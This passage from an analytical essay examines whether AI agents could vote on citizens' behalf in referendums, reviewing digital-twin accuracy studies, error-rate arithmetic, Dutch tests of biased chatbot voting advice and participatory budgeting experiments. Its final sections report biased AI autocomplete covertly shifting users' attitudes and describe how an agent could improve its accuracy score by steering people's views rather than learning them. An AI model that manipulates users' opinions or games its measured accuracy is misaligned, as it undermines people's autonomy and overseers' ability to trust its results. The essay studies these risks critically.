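The retest rate isn't a true ceiling either. Suppose a citizen would answer yes nine times out of ten, independently each time. The chance that two of their answers agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, but an agent that always predicts yes would match their answers 90% of the time. A normalised score of 1 can therefore leave room for improvement.

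(Gudiño and colleagues give a "test-retest" figure of 95% for the Brazilian data, but it measures something else. It estimates how closely two samples of that size would agree on the overall popularity of the proposals, and it has no bearing on whether individual volunteers would repeat their choices.)

### Predictions from a person's own answers

Studies since the Brazilian experiment have given models far more information about each person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. For a revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each participant's answers to 150 GSS questions. The researchers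 removed the answer being predicted from the model's input and dropped GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

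Given only a demographic description, a recent frontier model did just one percentage point better than the majority guess. It closed about two-thirds of the gap between the majority guess and the retest rate when given the interview and the survey answers. The first result makes the missing benchmark in the Brazilian experiment more worrying, although the two studies asked different questions in different countries.

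A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 75.2% after the researchers fine-tuned it on other participants' answers to the same questions. A voting agent usually couldn't be trained this way, because nobody has voted on the measure yet. A conventional statistical method with the same kind of training, but no interviews, reached 72.6%. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the survey data rather than the language model.

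The interviews could probably be much shorter. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy with the interview alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after designing the study and collecting the data.

A second line of research, on digital twins, has produced weaker results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building them, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 87.7% of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when retested. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects that researchers tested.

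*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put these twins through a harder test. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 preregistered outcomes on subjects including hiring algorithms, privacy and politics. Much of the material was new, so the models were less likely to have seen it in training.

The accuracy measure gives partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Random answers therefore score well, as the first row shows.

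| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A model given no information about the person achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over a demographic description. They did raise the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguish people who gave high answers from people who gave low ones, but only to 0.20, which is still low. If voters and predictions both split evenly on a yes/no ballot measure, a correlation of r means that a share (1 + r)/2 of the predictions are right, so a correlation of 0.20 would give 60% correct votes. Correlations were lower in some areas, including politics.

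### Why the results differ

One reason for the gap is the choice of statistic. Peng and colleagues note that the original version of the interview study calculated its correlation across questions for each person, whereas they calculated theirs across people for each question. A twin could score well on the first correlation by giving typical American answers, such as trusting scientists more than Congress, without using any information about the person it represents. Only the second correlation is relevant to a ballot measure, because everyone votes on the same question and the agents have to distinguish supporters from opponents.

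This doesn't explain everything. In the revised study, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between simulated and real answers to yes/no questions. This figure estimates the correlation between the underlying attitudes, so it is higher than an ordinary correlation between the answers themselves. If those attitudes follow a bell curve, 0.76 corresponds to about 77% correct predictions on an evenly split question, still far above 60%.

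The most likely reason for the difference is how closely the known answers relate to the new question. Park and colleagues predicted GSS answers from other GSS answers and from interviews about people's lives and views of society. They suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because this is "like predicting like". By their count, the interviews contained direct answers to about 10% of the GSS questions and some basis for inferring answers to about another 40%. Peng and colleagues instead predicted reactions to new situations, largely from personality tests, reasoning tasks and economic choices.

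This suggests that an hour of questions about taxes, migration and energy would help a voting agent predict a citizen's votes more than a long personality test would. It also suggests that accuracy would vary greatly between ballot measures, because the profile may include several questions similar to a vote on pensions but none similar to a vote on regulating gene editing.

The studies also used different models, but newer models alone don't seem to help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and none beat GPT-4.1 overall. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns also found no benefit from newer models or from combining several. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 is more recent than the models Peng and colleagues tested, so rerunning their studies with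 it would help separate the effect of the model from that of the questions.

### Groups and individuals

Much of the evidence people cite for or against digital twins concerns the average opinion of a group, which can be predicted accurately even when the predictions for individuals are wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 citizens would vote yes and the other 50 would vote no. If every agent voted against its owner's wishes, the total would still be 50 yes votes.

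In the Brazilian experiment, a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, gave a poor estimate of how popular each proposal was in the full sample, with an R² of about 30% (100% would be a perfect linear match). Predictions from LLMs fine-tuned on data from those 13 people raised the R² to about 75%. But the same kind of model got roughly three in ten individual choices wrong, even when trained on data from half of the volunteers. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total, but each one still misrepresents a person's choice.

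*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents it as an advantage that its system models only groups and uses no individual training records. On survey questions withheld from training, the system's predicted distributions of answers differed from the real ones by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for using the national figure. Such a system might be useful for forecasting a referendum, but it cannot distinguish between two citizens with the same demographic profile.

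Large errors in aggregate results prove that many individual predictions are wrong. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions as the digital twins of real survey participants. The results differed from the human surveys by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on around 28% of the questions. If the share of twins choosing an answer is 12 points higher than the share of people choosing it, at least 12% of the twins must have answered differently from the people they represent.

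The minimum share of wrong predictions was far higher on some questions. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins answered that China benefits more than the United States from trade between them, but only 42% of US adults held that opinion. At least 56% of the twins therefore answered differently from their owners. An older study, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, found that ChatGPT's simulated answers varied too little and that the same prompt gave different results over a three-month period.

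The twins did particularly badly on questions about current events. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins' figure was 46% both times. Their figure was close to the real one for Democrats but 19 points too high for Republicans in April, which suggests that the model's answers still reflected older Republican opinion. Verasight's twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Opinions can change within weeks during a referendum campaign, and many referendum subjects have never been polled before.

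### Whose choices are harder to predict

In the Brazilian experiment, all six LLMs predicted the choices of left-wing volunteers better than those of conservatives or centrists, and those of college graduates better than those of people without a degree. Some models predicted younger people slightly better. Some did better with men and others with women. The researchers retrained the models on equal numbers of volunteers from each group before making these comparisons, so the gaps don't simply reflect the larger number of left-wing volunteers.

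The American results agree on education but not on politics. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education and higher incomes, and for political moderates. In Pew's experiment, the average error was larger for Republicans (16.1 points) than for Democrats (13.6), and larger for Black adults (15.1) than for White adults (12.5). Those are errors in group averages, and estimates for smaller groups are noisier to begin with. The political pattern may depend on the country, the questions and the model.

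Richer personal data seems to narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. Park and colleagues compared the best-predicted and worst-predicted groups for several characteristics, and made the same comparison for how consistently people repeated their own earlier answers. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Characteristic | Prediction from demographics | Prediction from interview and survey | People's own retest |
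|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The last column matters because some groups answer less consistently than others, so no model could be expected to predict everyone equally well. With the full data, the remaining gaps between groups were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. The same model produced the first two columns, so the improvement came from the information, not from a newer LLM.

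The gap by religious attendance, however, grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and the interview on its own widened the gap by race by 1.8 points. Only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, so the evidence on education is weakest for the group that the earlier studies give most reason to worry about.

To match the accuracy in Park and colleagues' study, a voting agent would also need equally detailed profiles. Participants in the study received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Citizens who use a voting agent to save time may not spend two hours providing that detail, and for someone who skips most of the questionnaire, the demographic figures are probably a better guide.

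### Real ballots

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* comes closest to testing vote prediction on real referendums. The researchers gave nine LLMs the official information booklets for the 48 Swiss federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked the models to vote. A model's position on the Smartvote questionnaire did not predict the political direction of its referendum votes (the correlation was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with only nine models). The models cast their own votes and did not predict how individual citizens would vote, so the study can't show how accurate a voting agent would be.

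*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites 2023 work by Small and colleagues in which LLMs used people's earlier votes on policy statements to predict their votes on statements the models had not seen. It describes the predictions as accurate and well calibrated. This is close to what a voting agent would do, but agreeing with a statement online has no legal effect and usually is not preceded by a campaign.

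*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) compares an LLM's predictions with the votes that survey respondents say they cast. Those votes are for Democrats or Republicans, so party loyalty is a strong clue, one that is missing for many ballot measures. The study also leaves out people who did not vote, who have no vote to compare with a prediction. But a voting agent that acts when its owner is silent would cast most of its votes for such people.

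It's unclear how well accuracy on surveys carries over to decisions with consequences. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money. Interview and survey data greatly improved Claude's predictions of attitudes but not of choices in the games, where Claude did no better than a guess of the average choice. The fine-tuned models did slightly better than that guess, but they predicted the same choice for nearly everyone. The comparison with voting may be too pessimistic, because one vote in a secret ballot rarely affects the voter's income. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that 73% accuracy on a survey would carry over to votes.

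The best current evidence suggests that somewhat more than 70% of predictions would be right for an evenly split measure on a subject that the profile covers well. For an unfamiliar measure, the share could be 60% or lower. Both numbers are extrapolations from surveys and experiments. None of the studies above compared an agent's predictions with citizens' own choices on a new, contested ballot measure.

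Switzerland would be a good place to test how often an agent's predicted vote matches the citizen's own choice, since it holds federal votes four times a year. Swiss parties publish recommendations on each measure, so the test should also compare the agent's accuracy with that of following the citizen's party. If the agent were no more accurate, a long questionnaire would add little.

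## When do prediction errors change the result of a referendum?

If voting agents predict citizens' votes correctly 75% of the time, a referendum can produce the same winner as a vote by the citizens themselves or the opposite one, depending on how the wrong votes divide between the two sides.

Two error rates describe this. The false-no rate, f, is the share of would-be yes voters for whom the agent casts no. The false-yes rate, g, is the share of would-be no voters for whom it casts yes. If p is the share of citizens who would vote yes themselves, the recorded yes share is

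q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

The first term counts yes voters whose agents vote correctly, and the second counts no voters whose agents vote yes by mistake. Suppose that everyone uses an agent and that 52% of citizens would vote yes.

| False-no rate (f) | False-yes rate (g) | Correct votes | Recorded yes share (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 51% |
| 30% | 20% | 74.8% | 46% |

If 52% of citizens support a measure and their AI agents predict the votes of supporters and opponents with 75% accuracy, the share of yes votes, q, is 0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.51. The measure still passes, but its lead falls from four percentage points to two. If the agents are instead right about 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, their overall accuracy is almost the same, at 74.8%, but q is 0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.46 and the measure fails by eight points.

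The error rates also determine how much each citizen's vote is worth. A wrong vote counts for the other side, so a yes voter's agent with error rate f adds, on average, (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f votes to the yes side's lead. A no voter's agent with error rate g adds 1 − 2g votes to the no side's lead. When both rates are 25%, everyone has half a vote. When f is 30% and g is 20%, yes voters have 0.4 of a vote and no voters have 0.6.

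In a close referendum, a small difference between the error rates for supporters and opponents can change the result. With 52% support and 75% accuracy, error rates of 26% for supporters and 24% for opponents produce an exact tie. At 60% accuracy, which may be realistic for an unfamiliar measure, a gap of 0.8 percentage points would produce a tie.

Prediction errors do less damage if only some citizens use agents. If those citizens have the same views as everyone else, the 30% and 20% error rates reverse the result only when agents cast more than a third of the votes.

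In principle, officials could calculate the true share from the recorded total using p = (q − g)/(1 − f − g). With the unequal rates, this gives (0.46 − 0.20)/0.50 = 0.52, the true share. But they would need to know f and g for that particular measure, which means asking a sample of citizens to vote for themselves. If they estimated the false-no rate at 28% instead of 30%, the formula would give a tie. The corrected total would also no longer be a count of votes cast.

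### Why the two error rates differ

Agents predict some political groups better than others, and the supporters and opponents of a measure usually come from different groups. That alone can make f and g unequal. They can also differ for a less obvious reason, even when every probability is correct.

Suppose 40% of citizens each have an 85% chance of voting yes, and the other 60% each have a 30% chance. If they voted themselves, the expected yes share would be 52%, with 34 points from the first group and 18 from the second. But each agent casts its citizen's more likely vote, so every agent in the first group votes yes and every agent in the second votes no. The measure fails with 40% voting yes, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and 76% of the votes match what the citizens would have chosen.

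Officials could fix this by adding up the probabilities instead of the votes, which would give 52%. A citizen's ballot would then be a fraction such as 0.3. Alternatively, an agent could choose at random, with a 30% chance of voting yes for a citizen who has a 30% chance of voting yes. The total would then be right on average, but only about 65% of individual votes would be correct, compared with 76% when agents always cast the more likely vote.

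A confirmation threshold doesn't remove the problem, because it gives an advantage to the side whose supporters are easier to predict. With a threshold of 0.8, the agents would vote yes for the first group and ask everyone in the second. If all of those citizens replied, yes would get 58% of the votes cast. If a random half replied and the rest abstained, yes would get 70%.

### Independent and shared errors

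These calculations use average error rates. In any one referendum, the agents might make somewhat more or fewer mistakes by chance, and how much the number varies depends on whether their errors are independent.

In a referendum with a million citizens and f = g = 0.25, each recorded vote has a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the errors are independent, the variances add, so the standard deviation of the yes total is √187,500, or about 433 votes (0.04 percentage points). The expected total is 510,000 yes votes, which is 10,000 more than half, so random variation would practically never reverse the result. In a village of 1,000 citizens, however, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, and the yes side would lose its majority about 24% of the time.

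Suppose that all the agents use the same model. Its errors favour no on half of all measures, with f = 0.30 and g = 0.20, and yes on the other half, with the rates reversed. A measure with 52% support then gets either 46% or 56% of the votes cast. Half of such measures fail, however many people vote.

In this example, the false-yes and false-no rates both average 25% over many measures, so a test that pooled the measures would show no bias. To detect the bias, testers would have to report both rates for each measure separately.

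Even a small correlation between errors can make the yes share vary much more. If r is the correlation between the errors in any two citizens' recorded votes, the standard deviation of the yes share approaches √(0.1875r) in a large electorate. When r is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 4.3 percentage points, a hundred times that for a million votes with independent errors.

Correlated errors could come from a shared language model, the same misleading summary of a measure, or training data that predates a change in public opinion. Someone could also cause them deliberately. Hidalgo's marketplace of prediction algorithms would reduce the risk only if competing algorithms made different mistakes.

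### The Dutch chatbot tests

In the Netherlands, AI systems made similar mistakes for many different political profiles. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested four well-known chatbots. According to its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the authority used statements from two established voting advice applications to build profiles that matched the positions of different parties. It then asked the chatbots to recommend three parties for each profile and compared their advice with the party that the profile matched.

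*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that chatbots ranked either the right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. With one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA), almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly. There were fifteen parties, so if the profiles were spread evenly among them, two parties should together have come first in about 13% of cases.

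The chatbots assigned most left-progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-conservative profiles to the PVV, and almost never recommended centrist parties. The authority calls this a "vacuum-cleaner effect".

The test concerned advice on parties, and nobody's vote on a measure depended on it. Voters could ignore the advice, and the companies had not designed the chatbots as voting aids. The profiles were also artificial, but they should have been easier to match than most real citizens' views because each one followed a party's positions.

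A similar tendency in voting agents would matter most for a compromise that centrists support and both political flanks oppose. An agent that mistook centrists for members of either flank would vote "no" on their behalf. It would make few mistakes for opponents of the compromise, so the false-no rate would be much higher than the false-yes rate.

The authority repeated its test before the municipal elections of March 2026. NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok systematically overlooked local parties. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters*, attributes this to a relative lack of information about those parties. The four chatbots came from different companies but shared this failing, so a choice of suppliers doesn't guarantee independent errors. Local referendums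 could pose the same problem, since the models would have less text about the issues to learn from.

Smaller tools can also have the weaknesses of the language model they are built on. *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), a Dutch interior ministry memo, describes complaints that AI-generated voting aids had shown voters parties that did not exist and asked about matters outside the municipal council's control. The developer of one of them, keus.nl, took it offline and called it an experiment with too many defects. The tool was based on Claude, according to the minister's answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The minister considered the answers of such tools unreliable even when the tools were given very strict instructions.

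Shared errors would affect some groups of voters more than others. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 or older. If young people were also more likely to use voting agents, a biased model would distort their votes most.

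### AI ballots in participatory budgeting

The counting method can make a decision more or less sensitive to wrong ballots. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested this in *Generative AI Voting* (2024), mainly with data from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. The preprint covers 306 elections. The journal version (2026) covers 363, with more than 50,000 simulated voters, and reaches the same main conclusion. Many of these elections are simulated variations on a few real votes.

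Some of the data came from City Idea, a 2023 budgeting campaign in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose among 33 projects. In a survey before the vote, respondents made a hypothetical choice among five projects. The researchers also used data on the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, which they treated as choices between two options.

The researchers gave the language models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B a description of each voter's demographics, political views, attitudes to types of project and opinions on what makes an outcome fair, then asked for a ballot. In the budgeting votes, they compared ballots that let voters choose one project, approve several, score each project or divide a fixed number of points among them.

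The researchers measured consistency by comparing options in pairs and counting how often the AI and human choices matched. Consistency for individual voters was 82.3% in the US elections, 27.15% in the five-project survey and 5.2% in the actual Aarau vote. A conventional neural network did slightly better than the LLMs. The models are now several generations old, although GPT-4 Turbo gave answers very close to GPT-3.5's in the survey.

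The models' choices were also less consistent than humans' when the ballot format changed. Consistency between formats was 97.1% for humans, 72.1% for GPT-3.5 and 78.3% for Llama3-8B. A yes/no referendum avoids this problem, but an agent's vote could similarly depend on how the question is worded.

The researchers then counted the ballots under different rules. The usual rule, utilitarian greedy, funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. The method of equal shares, which Aarau used, divides the budget equally among voters and spends each voter's share only on projects they support.

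For example, 100 voters might have a budget of 100,000 francs. Sixty of them support projects A and B, which cost 50,000 francs each, and the other forty support project C, which costs 30,000. The greedy rule funds A and B and leaves nothing for the minority. Under equal shares, each voter controls 1,000 francs. The majority can pay for A but then has only 10,000 francs left, which is too little for B, and the minority can pay for C.

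AI and human ballots produced more similar outcomes under two proportional methods, equal shares and Phragmén's rule. Consistency under these methods averaged 68.8%, which was 30.7% higher than under the greedy rule, according to the preprint. This is partly because equal shares tends to fund more projects, which raises the measured consistency. When Majumdar and colleagues counted only as many winners as the greedy rule produced, consistency was still 21.4% higher under equal shares.

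They say the advantage arises because cheaper projects need little support. In the example above, agents could get ten of project C's forty votes wrong, and the remaining thirty supporters could still pay for it.

This kind of stability is weak evidence that agents represent people well. In Aarau, the equal shares voting rule still selected 84% of the winning projects when 80% of voters abstained. A rule that gives nearly the same result with most ballots missing will also do so when many ballots are wrong.

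A single yes/no referendum can't use this protection because the law either passes or fails, so there is no budget to divide between majority and minority. The researchers used simple majority for the study's US elections, which come closest to a referendum.

### Virtual democracy

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses mathematics to help explain which voting rules withstand prediction errors. It studies a related system that learns each person's preferences, predicts how they would rank the options in a new decision, and combines the predicted rankings. The researchers were developing the system with a non-profit that distributes donated food, to decide which organisation should receive each donation. The voters were donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Each compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients, and the models predicted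 about 90% of such comparisons correctly.

The researchers assume that predicted rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each one varies randomly around the voter's true ranking. If the two rankings disagree on d pairs of options, the prediction's probability is proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1. A small φ makes large mistakes very unlikely.

A voting rule called the Borda count is provably robust to such errors. With m options, each voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last. If one option's true average score is far enough above another's, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

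Rules that follow pairwise majorities lack this guarantee. When the majority preferences between pairs of options form a consistent order, these rules must adopt that order, regardless of how strongly individual voters prefer one option to another. Kahng and colleagues construct a case in which any such rule is likely to reverse the order of two options even though the true margins are substantial.

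Suppose, as a simpler example, that 60% of voters rank X just above Y and 40% rank Y ten places above X, so X has the majority. If φ is 0.5, the model reverses two neighbouring options a third of the time but almost never reverses options ten places apart. It therefore predicts that 0.60 × 2/3 = 40% of voters prefer X, and Y wins. The Borda count would put Y ahead even without prediction errors, because it counts the large gap in the minority's rankings.

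Unequal error rates like these could plausibly occur in a referendum. If most yes voters are lukewarm and most no voters are firmly opposed, agents will probably predict the yes voters less accurately. A narrow yes majority could then lose because its members care less. A referendum is supposed to count each opinion equally, though some people might welcome a system that gives more weight to strong opinions.

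With only two options, the Borda count gives one point to the preferred option and none to the other, so it is the same as simple majority and can no longer take strength of preference into account. Majority voting among many people already withstands independent errors with equal rates, so switching to Borda adds no protection. Unequal rates remain just as dangerous, and neither rule removes correlated errors.

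A referendum that asked citizens to rank several versions of a law would leave more room for robust rules. But the Aarau results suggest that agents' predictions of individual choices get much worse as the number of options grows.

### The comparison with abstention

A referendum without voting agents doesn't record everyone's preference either. Suppose again that 52% of all citizens support a measure, but only 40% of supporters vote, compared with 45% of opponents. The yes share among votes cast is 0.208/(0.208 + 0.216), or 49.1%, so the measure fails because of the five-point difference in turnout.

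Agents could now vote for the 57.6% of citizens who stayed silent, while everyone else continued to vote for themselves.

| What happens to silent citizens' votes | Yes share |
|---|---|
| They abstain | 49.1% |
| Agents vote, with both error rates at 25% | 50.8% |
| Agents vote, with f = 30% and g = 20% | 47.9% |
| They vote for themselves | 52.0% |

Agents with equal error rates restore the result that the majority wants, but agents with unequal rates take the result further from what citizens want than abstention did. Deciding whether to accept agents therefore requires comparing the size and direction of the distortions caused by their errors and by abstention, not just knowing that agents make mistakes or that many people don't vote.

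An agent that votes correctly more than half the time contributes more to a citizen's side, on average, than abstaining does. At 75% accuracy, it adds a net half a vote. But that accuracy is an average across citizens, and a citizen whose views the model consistently misreads would do better to abstain.

The Aarau study offers some evidence that agents can help. Majumdar and colleagues used survey answers to identify voters who resembled likely abstainers because they had little interest in politics, little trust in institutions or weak digital skills. They removed some of these voters' ballots, then replaced some or all of the removed ballots with AI ballots. In one comparison, 94 agents replaced voters from a group of 126 less engaged voters, out of 252 overall. Under equal shares, these agents recovered up to 50% more of the lost consistency than agents that replaced randomly chosen voters.

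The replacement ballots mostly restored funding to popular projects that had lost it when the original ballots were removed. However, everyone in this experiment had voted, so the researchers could compare the replacements with real ballots. People who never vote may differ from voters who resemble them in a survey. The result also comes from a budget vote in which many projects could win, and the recovery was weaker under the greedy rule.

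Some people abstain on purpose, so an agent that votes for them is not correcting an omission. *Aggregating Information by Voting* gives one reason abstaining can be sensible, which is that other voters may be better informed. It builds on the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet's argument that a large group can identify the better policy if its members judge independently. In the paper's model, the level of participation that results from such abstention is optimal even though the abstainers' information goes unused.

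That argument is strongest when everyone wants the same outcome and disagrees only about how to achieve it. If a measure helps tenants at landlords' expense, tenants who stay at home may lose influence. Majumdar and colleagues accept that AI representation might be undesirable for people who abstain deliberately, and limit their case to people who want to take part but face a barrier. A voting agent would therefore need an "abstain" option and need to ask citizens in advance what their silence means.

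## Can a questionnaire that adapts change the views it is meant to measure?

The false-yes and false-no rates are defined as if the agent had no effect on the citizen's own choice. Over years of use, however, an agent could change the citizen's view or stop representing it accurately. The wording and order of its questions can influence the answers. It can stop asking about subjects on which its predictions are confident, and so miss a change of mind. It can retrain on votes it cast itself. If it shows citizens a prediction of their opinion, their opinion may move towards the prediction.

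### Questions that influence the answers

The wording of a question can affect how a citizen answers it. "Should the canton spend more on buses?" and "Should the canton raise taxes to spend more on buses?" could describe the same measure, but only the second mentions the cost. The order of questions can matter too. A citizen asked about street lighting may think of safety after answering three questions about crime, or of electricity bills after answering questions about energy.

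An adaptive questionnaire gives people with different views different sequences of questions, whereas a fixed one at least gives everyone the same wording and order. If conservatives are asked about street lighting after questions on crime, and progressives after questions on energy, the order may account for part of the difference in their answers, and the preference model will wrongly count that part as political. An LLM that rewords each question for each person adds more variation. To measure these effects, the operator would have to give some citizens questions in random order, which yields less information per question.

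Open-ended questions have a similar problem if software helps to write the answers. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces the abstract of a March 2026 study in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI system suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had deliberately biased the suggestions, and a survey afterwards found that the participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

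PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that users' views shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift occurred even among people who accepted no suggestions. According to The Transmitter, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards undid the effect. A possible reason is that people who write with such a tool evaluate and elaborate on the AI's ideas instead of retrieving their own from memory, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes. A voting agent that suggests answers could have the same effect, even if nobody intended it to persuade.

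### Confidence without new answers

Suppose an agent estimates a 95% probability that a citizen opposes nuclear power, and it votes no on every energy measure for six years without ever asking them. If the citizen changes their mind in the second year, the agent gets no new information, so it keeps voting no on the same 95% estimate. Skipping questions with predictable answers saves time, but it also keeps the agent from finding out when those answers change.

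Self-training makes the problem worse by raising confidence without any new information. In the earlier example with three political positions, one yes from the citizen gave position 1 a probability of 0.59 and the measure a 0.52 probability of a yes. Suppose the agent asks for confirmation, gets no reply and votes yes by default. If the system stores this vote as the citizen's own, the probability of position 1 rises to 0.82. For a later measure with a = 2 and b = 0, confidence in a yes rises from 0.69 to 0.81. With a confirmation threshold of 0.8, the agent now votes on this later measure without asking the citizen, whereas it would have asked if the default vote had not been stored.

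Including machine-cast votes in an accuracy test also inflates the result. If an agent casts 90 of a citizen's 100 votes and correctly predicts six of the ten that the citizen casts personally, a test against the whole record gives 96% agreement, although the agent's success rate on the citizen's own choices is 60%.

### When the citizen and the model meet halfway

A small model illustrates what can happen when the citizen sees the predictions. The citizen's view starts at 0 on a political scale, and the system's estimate of it starts at 0.4. In each round, the citizen sees the estimate and shifts their view towards it by 10% of the gap. The system uses the citizen's response to move its estimate towards the citizen's view by 30% of the gap. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for a voting agent.

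| Round | Citizen's view | System's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.280 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.144 |
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.031 |
| Eventually | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

Agreement becomes perfect, but the citizen has moved a quarter of the way towards the system's original mistaken estimate. Rising agreement therefore doesn't prove that the agent is accurate. An operator who looked only at the last column would conclude that the agent had learned the citizen's view, when some of the agreement came from changing it.

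In general, if the citizen moves a share k of the gap in each round and the estimate moves a share l, the citizen ends up k/(k + l) of the way to the original estimate. If the two shares are equal, the citizen and the estimate meet halfway. If the system stops asking after the second round but continues to show its estimate, the citizen drifts to 0.208, more than half of the original error.

The views of people who dislike being predictable also change. If the citizen moves away from the estimate by 10% of the gap each time, the citizen's view and the estimate both settle at −0.2. They again agree perfectly, but the citizen has moved twice as far as in the original example.

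A shift of 0.1, which may seem trivial for one person, matters if many agents share the same error. Suppose citizens' views follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a ballot measure divides them evenly. If everyone's views shift by 0.1 in the same direction, the split becomes 54% to 46%.

### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a recommended video, which gets more views because the platform displays it prominently, so the prediction that people will watch it is self-fulfilling. A traffic forecast can instead cause its own error, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it.

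The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made reliable economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Let R(y) be the outcome when someone publishes the forecast y, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies y = R(y), because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right must touch the diagonal.

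More than one such forecast may exist, however. Suppose a forecast of 45% yes leads to a 45% yes vote, and a forecast of 55% leads to 55%. Either forecast would be accurate, so by choosing which to publish, the forecaster would choose the winner. Gersbach and Martinelli's proposal to publish the twins' result before citizens vote would create a public forecast of this kind. *The democratic ethics of artificially intelligent polling* (2025) argues that detailed AI forecasts could be good for elections, though it also considers the objection that polls hinder independent judgment.

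Machine learning adds individual predictions and repeated retraining. Call the current model φ and its replacement θ, and let D(θ) be the data people produce once θ is in use. The replacement's error in use is then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right is the new model's error on today's data. The bracketed term is the change in that error as people respond to the new model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the bracketed term "steering". A voting agent can improve its score either way, and we can't tell which it did from the score alone.

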